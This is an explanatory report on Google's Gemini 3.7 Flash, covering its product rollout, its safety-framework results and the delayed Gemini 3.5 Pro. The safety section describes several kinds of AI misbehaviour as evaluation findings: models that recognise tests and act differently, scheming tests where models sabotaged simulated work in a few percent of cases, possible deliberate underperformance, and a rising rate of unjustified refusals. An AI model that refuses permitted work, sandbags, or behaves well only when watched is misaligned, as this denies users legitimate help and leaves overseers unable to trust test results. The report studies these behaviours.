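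- On July 14, it added more countries, including India, Japan, Canada and Australia, and all of the Gemini app's languages for Ultra subscribers.
- On July 16, it added Pro subscribers in the United States, in English.
- On July 30, it added Pro subscribers in more than 160 other countries.

The European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria remained excluded.

In the launch post, Google promised that the new model would make Spark more efficient at knowledge work, better at using Workspace applications, and more accurate in complex jobs that combine several skills. Its examples were consolidating files, drafting emails and updating status documents.

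Google published no measurement of Spark to support this. Google DeepMind's model card lists Spark as one of the places to use 3.7 Flash, but the card's benchmarks test the model, not the product. On AutomationBench, the most relevant of them, 3.7 Flash completed many more business workflows than 3.6 Flash. Spark probably benefited from the same improvement, but its success rate can't be inferred from that score because Spark has its own tools and stops to ask the user questions, while the benchmark's agents have to finish without help. Google could have reported how often Spark finished a task without correction, or how often users had to take over.

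"More efficient" is the most doubtful part of the claim. On Artificial Analysis's tests, 3.7 Flash produced more tokens per task than 3.6 Flash. Spark subscribers don't pay for those tokens directly, but the Gemini app limits usage by computing power, and complex requests use up more of the allowance. If Spark also used more tokens per task, some subscribers may have reached their limits sooner. But a task that succeeds on the first attempt uses less of the allowance than one the user has to repeat. Google hasn't released the figures that would show which effect was larger.

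Users weren't in a good position to judge how much 3.7 Flash improved Spark, either. Pro subscribers outside the United States had had Spark for only two weeks when the model changed. Google was also improving the software around the model, so some of the improvement since early July didn't come from 3.7 Flash. On July 13 Google let Spark retrieve several sources in parallel, which makes complex tasks faster with any model, and on July 14 it let Spark edit existing spreadsheets and presentations.

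### AI Mode in Google Search

In AI Mode, the user asks Google Search a question in ordinary language, Google's software runs multiple searches, and a Gemini model writes an answer with links to web pages. The user can then ask follow-up questions. According to PPC Land (2026), Google began AI Mode in March 2025 as an experiment for subscribers, opened it to everyone in the United States that May, and expanded it to more than 40 countries in October.

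Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced on X on August 14 that Google had added Gemini 3.7 Flash to AI Mode. Google's launch post for the model hadn't mentioned Search. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 3.7 Flash To AI Mode In Search* reported that Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide could use the model in English. They had to click the "+" icon in the search bar and pick 3.7 Flash from a menu that also offered "Auto" and "Pro".

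Stein wrote that the model was "better at following instructions + understanding your intent" but gave no figures. Three weeks earlier, he had praised a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in much the same words. Google added that model to Search in July, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). The descriptions were so general that a subscriber had little basis for choosing 3.7 Flash over the other options without trying the same question on each.

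For everyone else, the default was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, as it had been since May 19. Free users can't choose a model in AI Mode. But 3.5 Flash may not have generated every answer. Google's Rajan Patel said in July that Search sends some queries to 3.5 Flash-Lite, depending on the question, and Stein didn't say whether the automatic selection could also pick 3.7 Flash.

Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode on the day of its release in December 2025, and did the same with 3.5 Flash in May. With 3.7 Flash, however, Google kept the free service on a model two versions older than the one subscribers could select, and it has not explained why.

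### One request in both products

Suppose someone is flying to London on Friday for a meeting, and the airline cancels the flight on Thursday. They ask both products to find another way to get there and to sort out the meeting if they'll be late.

In AI Mode, the model would look for other flights, the airline's rebooking rules and perhaps trains, then write an answer with links. The user could ask which options arrive before noon and get a shorter list, but would still have to book the ticket, move the meeting and tell the other participants.

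Spark could start by searching Gmail for the original booking and checking the calendar for the meeting time. It would then look up flights and suggest one. If the user agreed, it could begin the booking in a browser and hand over to them for payment. It could also find a later meeting time that suits everyone, propose the calendar change and draft an email to the participants. Google designed Spark to ask the user before it adds events or sends emails.

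The two products therefore depend on different strengths of the model. In AI Mode, the model mainly has to understand the question and summarize the sources correctly, and the user may notice a wrong answer before buying a ticket. In Spark, it has to make a long series of correct tool calls, and misreading a date in the first email could make every later step wrong. Better planning and tool use, the improvements Google stressed most, should matter much more in Spark.

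Spark and AI Mode overlap somewhat, since Google also announced agents for Search in May, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026). However, choosing 3.7 Flash from the AI Mode menu in August changed which model wrote the answer but didn't turn AI Mode into a personal agent like Spark.

### The Gemini chat and the other channels

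Google initially said that individuals could use 3.7 Flash only through Spark, but that changed within a day. Late on August 13, the model replaced 3.6 Flash in the menu of the ordinary Gemini chat on Android, iOS, the web and macOS (Li, 2026, *Gemini app gets 3.7 Flash*). Google had offered 3.6 Flash to all users of the app, so free users probably got 3.7 Flash too, although Li doesn't mention subscriptions. If they did, a free user could have had 3.7 Flash in the Gemini app but still 3.5 Flash in AI Mode.

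Google DeepMind's model card doesn't list the ordinary chat or AI Mode among the channels, so it is an incomplete guide to where people could use the model.

Developers had access from launch day through the Gemini API, Google AI Studio, Android Studio and Antigravity. Businesses could use the Gemini Enterprise app or build their own agents on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

### When the products changed models again

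On September 2, 19 days after 3.7 Flash reached AI Mode, Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash to the menu for Pro and Ultra subscribers, this time on the model's release day. Stein's screenshot of the new menu no longer showed 3.7 Flash, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode*. Google didn't offer the older model to free users either, which Search Engine Roundtable found somewhat surprising in *Google Search Using Gemini 3.8 Flash In AI Mode* (2026).

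These quick changes are a problem for website owners who track how often AI Mode links to their pages. A site could appear more often in September than in August only because a different model wrote the answers. Search Engine Journal advised recording the model's name with every test.

The date for Spark is less certain, because Google didn't announce one. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, which Google published on September 2, said that Pro and Ultra subscribers could use 3.8 Flash "across the Gemini app", which included Spark. That makes September 2 the most likely date, though Google had named Spark in August and didn't this time. The copy of Google's release notes in Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026) has no entry for a switch to 3.8 Flash, but it also has none for the switch to 3.7 Flash, so the omission doesn't prove that Spark stayed on the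 older model.

| Product | 3.7 Flash arrived | Who could use it | Next known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | August 13 | Pro and Ultra subscribers in over 160 countries | Probably September 2, to 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini chat | Late on August 13 | Probably all users | September 2, when subscribers got 3.8 Flash |
| AI Mode | August 14 | Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide, in English | September 2, to 3.8 Flash |
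| Developer and business products | August 13 | Developers and business customers | 3.8 Flash added September 2; 3.7 Flash still supported |

In October, Google began merging Spark into the main Gemini chat as "Task", according to *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026). On November 17, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that the agent, now called Tasks in Gemini, was free in six countries, which Releasebot lists as the United States, India, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The free version launched on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so free users never had the agent with 3.7 Flash.

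## What Google's safety tests found

Before releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind tested whether it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or manipulate people, and whether it could speed up AI research or escape human control. Google DeepMind concluded that the model reached none of the capability levels that would have triggered a formal review of its safeguards. It did cross two early-warning thresholds, one for cyberattacks and one for weapons. Google's models had been crossing the cyberattack threshold for more than a year, but in February Gemini 3.1 Pro had stayed below the weapons threshold.

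### Alert thresholds, tracked levels and critical levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains Google's rules for these risks. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 17. For each risk, Google identified the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A model with those abilities has reached a critical capability level (CCL).

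Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". There are two so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for a model's ability to get around human oversight.

An alert threshold is an early warning for a CCL. Google doesn't run its full tests on every model, so a model could reach a CCL between rounds of testing. Google therefore sets the alert threshold slightly below the CCL.

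| Threshold | What it means | What Google does next |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach the CCL soon | Assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| TCL | Without safeguards, the model could raise the risk of significant harm | Adds safeguards in proportion and assesses the remaining risk |
| CCL | Without safeguards, the model could raise the risk of severe harm | Does the same, writes a safety case and protects the model against theft |

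A safety case is an argument that the safeguards have reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level, set out so that others can check it. Theft matters because someone with their own copy of a model could remove its safeguards.

The response plan for an alert usually involves more safeguards, but Google can move the alert threshold instead if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant. That makes sense if the threshold was too low, but it also means that Google can change what triggers its own alerts. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, welcomed the TCLs but criticized the reliance on Google's internal judgment. The framework doesn't commit Google to consulting outside experts at any particular point, and it doesn't specify who can block a release.

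Google considers a model safe enough to release if it reaches no TCL or CCL. The release decision therefore depends heavily on how Google decides that a model has not reached a level.

### A Flash model with its own assessment

Google gave 3.7 Flash its own safety assessment. It hadn't run a full assessment of 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash, arguing that neither was materially more dangerous than 3.1 Pro. For those two models, it relied on 3.1 Pro's results and some extra tests for cyberattacks.

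The model card doesn't explain the change. Under the framework, a new version needs a full assessment if it has improved enough to undermine the earlier argument for its safety. If Google was applying that rule, its safety staff considered 3.7 Flash a bigger step than 3.6 Flash, which would support the claim of substantial progress in three weeks. But the reason may be more routine. Google tested 3.1 Pro two months before it introduced TCLs, so the old results couldn't show whether a newer model had reached one.

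These are the results for the two models that Google tested in full:

| Risk | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold reached; TCL and CCL not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
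| AI research ability | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Below the alert threshold of an earlier, exploratory level | TCL not reached |

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The most informative of Google's weapons tests is red teaming, in which experts play an attacker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how experts write a scenario and divide it into stages, each with a summary of what someone could find from the internet alone. They then try to get something more useful from the model. The improvement over the internet is called uplift.

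Gemini 3.7 Flash offered what Google DeepMind calls "a modest capability uplift", while Gemini 3 Pro had offered minimal uplift in November 2025, mostly by saving time. In both scenarios Google tested, some of the experts got accurate, usable information for every stage from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which put the model at the alert threshold.

Google said it rated Gemini 3.7 Flash below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) because the model's average red-teaming score was modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

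Both reasons have some merit. The CCL concerns attackers with low to medium resources, who may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Outside specialists who tested Gemini 3 Pro for chemical and biological risks found that it could save time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes made them do worse. Laboratory work also takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Google DeepMind describes such tests as highly uncertain proxies for actual harm, so they could overstate the danger.

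But an average doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. If two experts out of ten got everything they wanted and the other eight got very little, the average would be modest, yet a group with one well-trained member might do as well as the best two. The card doesn't include the number of experts, their scores or how much steering they needed, so a reader can't tell whether the model was far below the CCL or just below it.

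The TCL result is harder to understand. The TCL is defined almost the same way as the CCL but concerns less serious harm, so one would expect a model to reach the TCL first. Yet Gemini 3.7 Flash got close enough to the CCL to set off the alert without reaching the TCL. Google's explanations are also hard to reconcile. Google ruled out the TCL because the model lacks the depth needed "to complete priority harm journeys", but in the CCL tests some experts did complete "the full harm journey".

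Those experts may have filled the gaps with their own knowledge, or Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels. The GovAI reviewer had already complained that the framework doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, and this result shows why that matters.

Google had the more cautious option of classifying 3.7 Flash as a model for which it "cannot rule out" a CCL, and then adding safeguards as if the model had reached it. Google couldn't at first rule out the CBRN level for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, but later decided that the model was below it. For 3.7 Flash, it ruled out both levels with "reasonable confidence".

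Some increase in this area was to be expected, since 3.7 Flash also did better than 3.6 Flash on ordinary biology benchmarks. But the exact size of the increase since 3.1 Pro isn't very meaningful, because the tests and the alert threshold may have changed since Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, even though the definition of the CBRN CCL hasn't.

### Cyberattacks

Google published two sentences on cyberattacks, reporting that the model reached the alert threshold but not the CCL and that Google continues to use safeguards. To reach the CCL, the model would have to help with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

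Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger this alert, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also triggered it. The alert shows only that 3.7 Flash is somewhere between the threshold and the CCL, as much weaker models already were.

The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't include detailed cybersecurity scores, which would help readers judge how difficult the tests were for the model. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Those scores showed that the first set had become too easy and that the second still left plenty of room for improvement. The large lead 3.7 Flash has over 3.1 Pro in coding made an improvement in cybersecurity especially likely, because repairing software and breaking into it require some of the same skills.

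### Manipulation and AI research

Google tested for manipulation by studying how conversations with the model changed people's beliefs and behavior. Gemini 3.7 Flash had some influence, but not enough to reach the alert threshold. Google added that its tests may not reveal everything the model can do, and that an attacker could use the model on many people at once.

A model can be quite persuasive and still be below this threshold. Google DeepMind reported that 3.1 Pro's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6, compared with a method that didn't use AI. Suppose that the other method changes the minds of 20% of people, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9:

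0.9 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.47

About 47% of people would change their minds after talking to the model. Google published this figure as a maximum, so the typical effect was presumably smaller. The card has no equivalent figure for 3.7 Flash.

Two CCLs cover AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash can complete individual coding tasks but can't chain them into a whole research project without human help.

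These standards are also demanding. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution cut it to 94. Google still placed it below the alert threshold. So the result for 3.7 Flash means that it can't replace a research team, though it may well be very useful to one.

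### When a model recognizes a test

The last set of tests concerns the danger that a model might work against the people in charge of it. Google measures the model's situational awareness, meaning its ability to find and use relevant facts about the setting it runs in, and its stealth, meaning its ability to get around basic oversight.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as good at stealth as 3.1 Pro and better at situational awareness. It could tell that it was in a testing environment, but it couldn't get past the restrictions there. On the awareness test, 3.1 Pro had already succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently, but its results on the others were uneven.

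Google tests the two abilities together because it thinks a model would need both to do severe harm, for example by secretly sabotaging code or research. It considers basic awareness enough for this, but thinks the model's stealth would have to match that of the best humans. 3.7 Flash therefore stayed below the TCL mainly because its stealth was weak. The GovAI reviewer called the definition of this TCL "notably vague" and found it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

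Awareness of testing also makes the other results less reliable, because safety tests are meant to predict how a model will act in normal use. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it normally would. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which would make a dangerous skill look weaker than it is.

There is some evidence of the first effect in Gemini models. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, an automated tool that gives a model simulated work to do as an agent and checks whether it sabotages the work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% under stronger provocation. Sometimes they correctly recognized a scenario as a test and then usually acted more safely, although in some cases recognizing the test led them to misbehave.

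For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all scenarios, but recognizes half of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its rate of misbehavior in the other half is then 4%, double the overall rate. Correcting for this distortion requires knowing how often the model recognized a test.

The card contains no evidence that 3.7 Flash deliberately underperformed, but it also doesn't describe any attempt to look for such evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of CBRN risk.

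### Everyday content safety

Google also checks for more ordinary failures, such as answers that break its content policies. It publishes only the change from the previous model:

| Automated test | Change from 3.6 Flash, in percentage points | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +1.17 | Worse |
| Multilingual safety | −0.48 | Better |
| Image-to-text safety | 0 | No change |
| Tone of refusals | −0.47 | Worse |
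| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | Worse |

Google DeepMind described this as similar performance to 3.6 Flash, which is fair for changes of this size. If the text score is the share of answers that the automated grader flags, the model produced about 12 more flagged answers per thousand. Without the starting level, we can't tell whether that is a small relative increase or a doubling.

Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. The cards for 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash all contain exactly the same sentence about this finding. The finding is plausible because automated graders make mistakes, but a count of how many flagged answers were real violations would make it more convincing.

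Human testers from outside the development team got slightly better results. They found content safety similar to or better than 3.6 Flash's, and the model met Google's requirements for child safety.

The rise in unjustified refusals is small, but this score also got worse with 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash, each compared with the model before it. Google warns against comparing figures from different cards, so the increases shouldn't be added up. Still, four increases in a row suggest that Google's models have become slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that look risky. 3.7 Flash's refusal to fix a security flaw in the Ruby on Rails test may be an example.

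### The updated safeguards

At the launch, Google promised updated safeguards against the use of the model for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the two areas in which it had reached an alert threshold. These safeguards are separate from the confirmations in Gemini Spark, which mostly protect users from the agent's mistakes.

Google didn't describe what it had updated. The framework lists the kinds of measures Google can use: training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, acting against accounts, verifying users, paying outsiders to report weaknesses, and detecting and blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Google DeepMind said the stronger safeguards for 3.6 Flash were meant to resist jailbreaks, and that it had also trained that model not to refuse beneficial requests. The 3.7 card lists jailbreak resistance as a known limitation that Google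 is still working on.

The card doesn't include a figure for how often jailbreaks succeed, before or after the update. The safeguards may be much better, but readers can't check this from the card. The only related measurement is of unjustified refusals, which got slightly worse even though Google wanted to leave beneficial uses open.

### When the full report appeared

A model card covers each risk in only a sentence or two. Google puts the details in a separate framework report, like the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which covered the test methods, many of the scores and the findings of outside testers. The report for 3.7 Flash wasn't ready when Google released the model on August 13. Two days later, Google was still promising in the model card to publish it "shortly". By September 3, the card linked to it.

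People could therefore use the model for at least two days, and possibly up to three weeks, before they could read the full report on its safety tests. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out on September 2, possibly before the report did.

The delay didn't violate Google's own framework, which requires an internal assessment before a release but doesn't commit Google to publishing a report by any date. Its firmest commitment on disclosure is that Google "aims" to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses a material risk that safeguards haven't dealt with. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't get its own report. Its model card referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which in late July was still the only one named on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page.

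Google DeepMind also relied on the 3.7 Flash tests for the next model, 3.8 Flash, instead of assessing it in full. It found no material increase in dangerous abilities and concluded from the 3.7 results that 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL. Google had done the same with 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but it ran extra cyber tests on them because earlier models had reached the alert threshold for cyber. By September, models had reached two such thresholds, and the 3.8 card mentions no extra tests for either.

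## The delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro and the models that came instead

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship it had promised for June 2026. It listed the model as "coming soon" until at least early September, then unveiled a new generation, Gemini 4, at the end of that month. It doesn't appear to have announced that it was cancelling 3.5 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out during this delay, and much of the coverage of its launch was about the missing 3.5 Pro.

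### What Google said about 3.5 Pro

Google's own statements were few and short:

- On May 19, Google said that its staff were already using 3.5 Pro and that it expected to release the model the next month.
- On July 21, Google was testing the model with partners and planned to launch it "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Work on the next generation had begun with what Google called its "most ambitious pre-training run yet".
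- In early August, a spokesperson told Fortune that 3.5 Pro was in testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.
- On August 13, the day 3.7 Flash came out, Google declined to discuss the fate of 3.5 Pro with Axios.
- On September 3, Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon", according to Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*.

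Nolan counted three missed deadlines by August, including the original June date and another in mid-July.

Gemini 3.5 Pro appeared on Arena in July and disappeared after 30 minutes, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). One user had time for a single drawing test.

*Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 30 that the expected model "never came out". Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, seems to be the last model Google released under the Pro name. It was still labeled a preview in September, when Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* used it as the Pro model for comparison.

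### Why it was late

Google never publicly explained the delay. The closest it came was on Alphabet's July earnings call, when an analyst asked chief executive Sundar Pichai whether Gemini could stay at the frontier. Pichai said Google needed to improve at coding, especially by agents, but didn't say this was delaying 3.5 Pro.

Reporters did link the delay to coding, mostly through anonymous sources. According to Southern's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (2026), Bloomberg reported on July 16 that coding was part of the problem. Android Authority's *Google's next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026) added that the model was still weak at coding even though Google had recently updated the training data. Three DeepMind engineers also blamed the delay on a failure to prioritize coding. One of them told Nolan that the mistakes began in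 the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

Other reports added internal causes for the delay. People who spoke to Reuters described a shortage of computing power at Google DeepMind, disagreements among Gemini's leaders and slow decision-making. Axios cited poor morale as one cause. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had discarded candidates for the new Pro model because they didn't improve enough on Flash.

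Weak coding performance is the best-supported of these explanations, because several news organizations reported it and Pichai admitted it. It is also compatible with the Journal's account. A Pro model costs more to run, so it has to be clearly better than Flash to be worth selling, and Flash was improving quickly at coding, where Pro was weak.

In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google may have shelved 3.5 Pro and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. Two days later, Axios suggested that Google might scrap 3.5 Pro and make a Gemini 4 Pro its next large model. Both predictions were nearly right, but neither cited a decision by Google, so they don't show that Google had given up on 3.5 Pro by August.

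### The change of leadership at Google DeepMind

On August 5, eight days before 3.7 Flash came out, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the laboratory he had cofounded. He became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced the same day that he was leaving to start a company with three colleagues.

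Google didn't attribute the change to late models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and a spokesperson said the moves by Hassabis and Dean were unconnected. Hassabis told staff in a memo that he was making the move because artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, was close and he wanted to concentrate on it. Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the news, according to a report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext.

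One DeepMind engineer thought the trouble with the models might have sped up the reorganization. That is plausible, since Pichai called for faster work and a focus on the frontier in his memo, but it's one employee's opinion.

Gemini 3.7 Flash must have been nearly finished on August 5, so the change in leadership can't explain it. Kavukcuoglu had also helped run the program as chief technology officer before his promotion gave him more power over it. He had been closely involved in recent releases, and an Axios source said he was more involved than Hassabis.

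### Were the Flash releases a strategy or a cover?

Google released four Flash models in the 106 days from May 19 to September 2. After the launch of 3.7 Flash, Kavukcuoglu posted a chart of three months of progress. The first and last columns below are the figures he gave, and the middle one has the scores for 3.6 Flash that Google announced at the launch:

| Benchmark | 3.5 Flash, May | 3.6 Flash, July | 3.7 Flash, August |
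|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 37.0% | 49.0% | 65.3% |
| Code Arena, web development (Elo) | 1506 | 1538 | 1588 |
| AutomationBench | 13.4% | 17.0% | 30.4% |

More than half of each gain came with 3.7 Flash. The chart shows three of the tests on which 3.7 Flash improved most, so it makes the model's overall progress look greater than it was. It also leaves out other companies' models. In the same week, SemiAnalysis pointed out that Google ranked eighth among AI laboratories on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

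There is good evidence that Google chose this pace. In July, before 3.7 Flash was public, Pichai told analysts to expect new models "almost at a monthly cadence". The Journal's sources said Flash models need less computing power to modify, so several research teams can try different ideas at once. A cheap model that keeps improving was also a sensible product for Google, which was short of computing capacity while demand was growing. Its APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

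But Google hadn't planned to sell Flash instead of Pro. It had promised the larger model for June, continued to test it, and kept it on its website for two months after the deadline. Pichai also said that Google's first priority in dividing up its AI chips was to have what it needed to compete at the frontier.

Google seems to have wanted both the Pro and Flash models but finished only Flash, the smaller one. The Flash releases gave it something to announce during the delay, but no source shows that this was their purpose. Outside testers also found the Flash models to be real improvements, so "cover" is a poor description of them.

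### Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, at the same introductory price as 3.7 Flash. Google Cloud's guide compares the two:

| Benchmark | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.6% | 90.8% | +9.2 |
| τ³-Banking | 30.9% | 38.1% | +7.2 |
| SWE-Atlas | 48.0% | 51.9% | +3.9 |
| CharXiv | 84.5% | 86.2% | +1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.4% | 61.6% | +1.2 |
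| GDP.pdf | 34.0% | 35.0% | +1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45.7% | 45.4% | −0.3 |

The largest gains are again in agent work, while scores for knowledge and document reading hardly changed. The size of the Terminal-Bench gain is doubtful, though, because Google's August model card listed 3.7 Flash at 85.8% on the same version of the test. Using that figure reduces the improvement from 9.2 points to 5.0.

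The result on DeepSWE v1.1 is more impressive. Shao reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of its attempts at the high level, compared with the 65.3% Google had published for 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort did equally well but cost $11.84 per task, five times the $2.36 for 3.8 Flash. Once Google's discount ends in January, Opus will still cost about two and a half times as much if its own price doesn't change.

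Google said the gains came because 3.8 Flash "works harder", taking extra reasoning steps and calling tools repeatedly. It had described 3.7 Flash similarly three weeks earlier. This time it admitted that the extra work uses more tokens, and told developers who need to save them that they could stay on 3.7 Flash, which Google still fully supports.

Google also said that long-running loops of AI agents had helped "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". This claim was more direct than those in its earlier Flash announcements, such as August's, which only described three agents helping to train a model for robots. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the release a giant leap for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Google didn't say how much of the improvement came from the loops or how much people supervised them, so it's hard to judge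 whether Yao was exaggerating.

### Four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, four weeks after 3.8 Flash. At first, only a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders could use it. Google claimed better results than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Bloomberg reported the same day that some Google employees had found the model disappointing in internal tests, but Google called this inaccurate. On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

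Three more models followed by November 18:

| Model | General release | Google's intended use | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | October 13 | The hardest problems, with faster answers than Carbon | $2 / $10 through November 30, then $4 / $20 |
| Carbon | Between October 13 and November 12 | The longest projects and deep research | $2 / $10 through November 30, then $4 / $20 |
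| Hydrogen | November 12 | Everyday coding and agent work | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| Neon | November 18 | Deep reasoning in software, office work and science | $3 / $15 |

Argon filled the role that Google had planned for 3.5 Pro, and it can write much longer responses than the Flash models. A single response can run to nearly a million tokens, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, compared with about 65,000 for 3.7 Flash. Argon was also cheap for a flagship. Willison noted that Artificial Analysis had spent $2,407 to run its tests on Argon, compared with $1,623 for 3.8 Flash and $5,324 for GPT-6 Astra. At the later price, Argon's figure would double but remain slightly below Astra's.

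But Argon didn't stay at the top for long. Google had dropped Argon from its line-up chart by the time Neon came out. In that chart, Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index and Carbon scored 60, even though Carbon's regular price is a third higher than Neon's.

### Which model is the workhorse now?

Gemini 3.8 Flash took over from 3.7 Flash in September, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen took over most of its role in November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called Hydrogen "our daily driver for agentic workflows". *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) described it as the workhorse tier below Carbon and Argon. Google also made Hydrogen the model for the free tier and for the AI features in Search. The handover isn't complete, since Google DeepMind was still calling 3.8 Flash its "most intelligent workhorse model yet" in late November.

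Hydrogen will cost the same per token as the Flash models once their discount ends, and it is much stronger. *谷歌发布 Gemini 4 Hydrogen 模型* (杨, 2026) reports that, at its default level, Hydrogen finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash and scores 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 18.2% for 3.8 Flash. It even beat Argon on the Intelligence Index, 51 to 50.

Google also wants developers to use Hydrogen with its larger models. Its *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator* introduced an option in Antigravity that does this automatically. In a test that 杨 described, switching between models this way came close to Carbon's success rate while using 24% less of the user's allowance and finishing 19% sooner.

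### Did the methods of 3.7 Flash carry over?

Google had promised to bring the "algorithmic innovations" of 3.7 Flash to later models. It almost certainly did so with 3.8 Flash, because it built that model on 3.7 Flash, and any changes from the earlier training would have carried over. But in its announcement of 3.8 Flash, Google doesn't mention those innovations and credits new ones, including demanding training in cybersecurity.

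There is even less evidence about Gemini 4's connection to 3.7 Flash. Pichai said in July that the new generation would need a much larger base model, so Google couldn't have made it just by training 3.7 Flash further. Google could still have reused the later stages of training, where 3.7 Flash probably improved most, but it doesn't appear to have said whether it did. The only visible carryover is agentic video understanding, a feature that became generally available with Argon.
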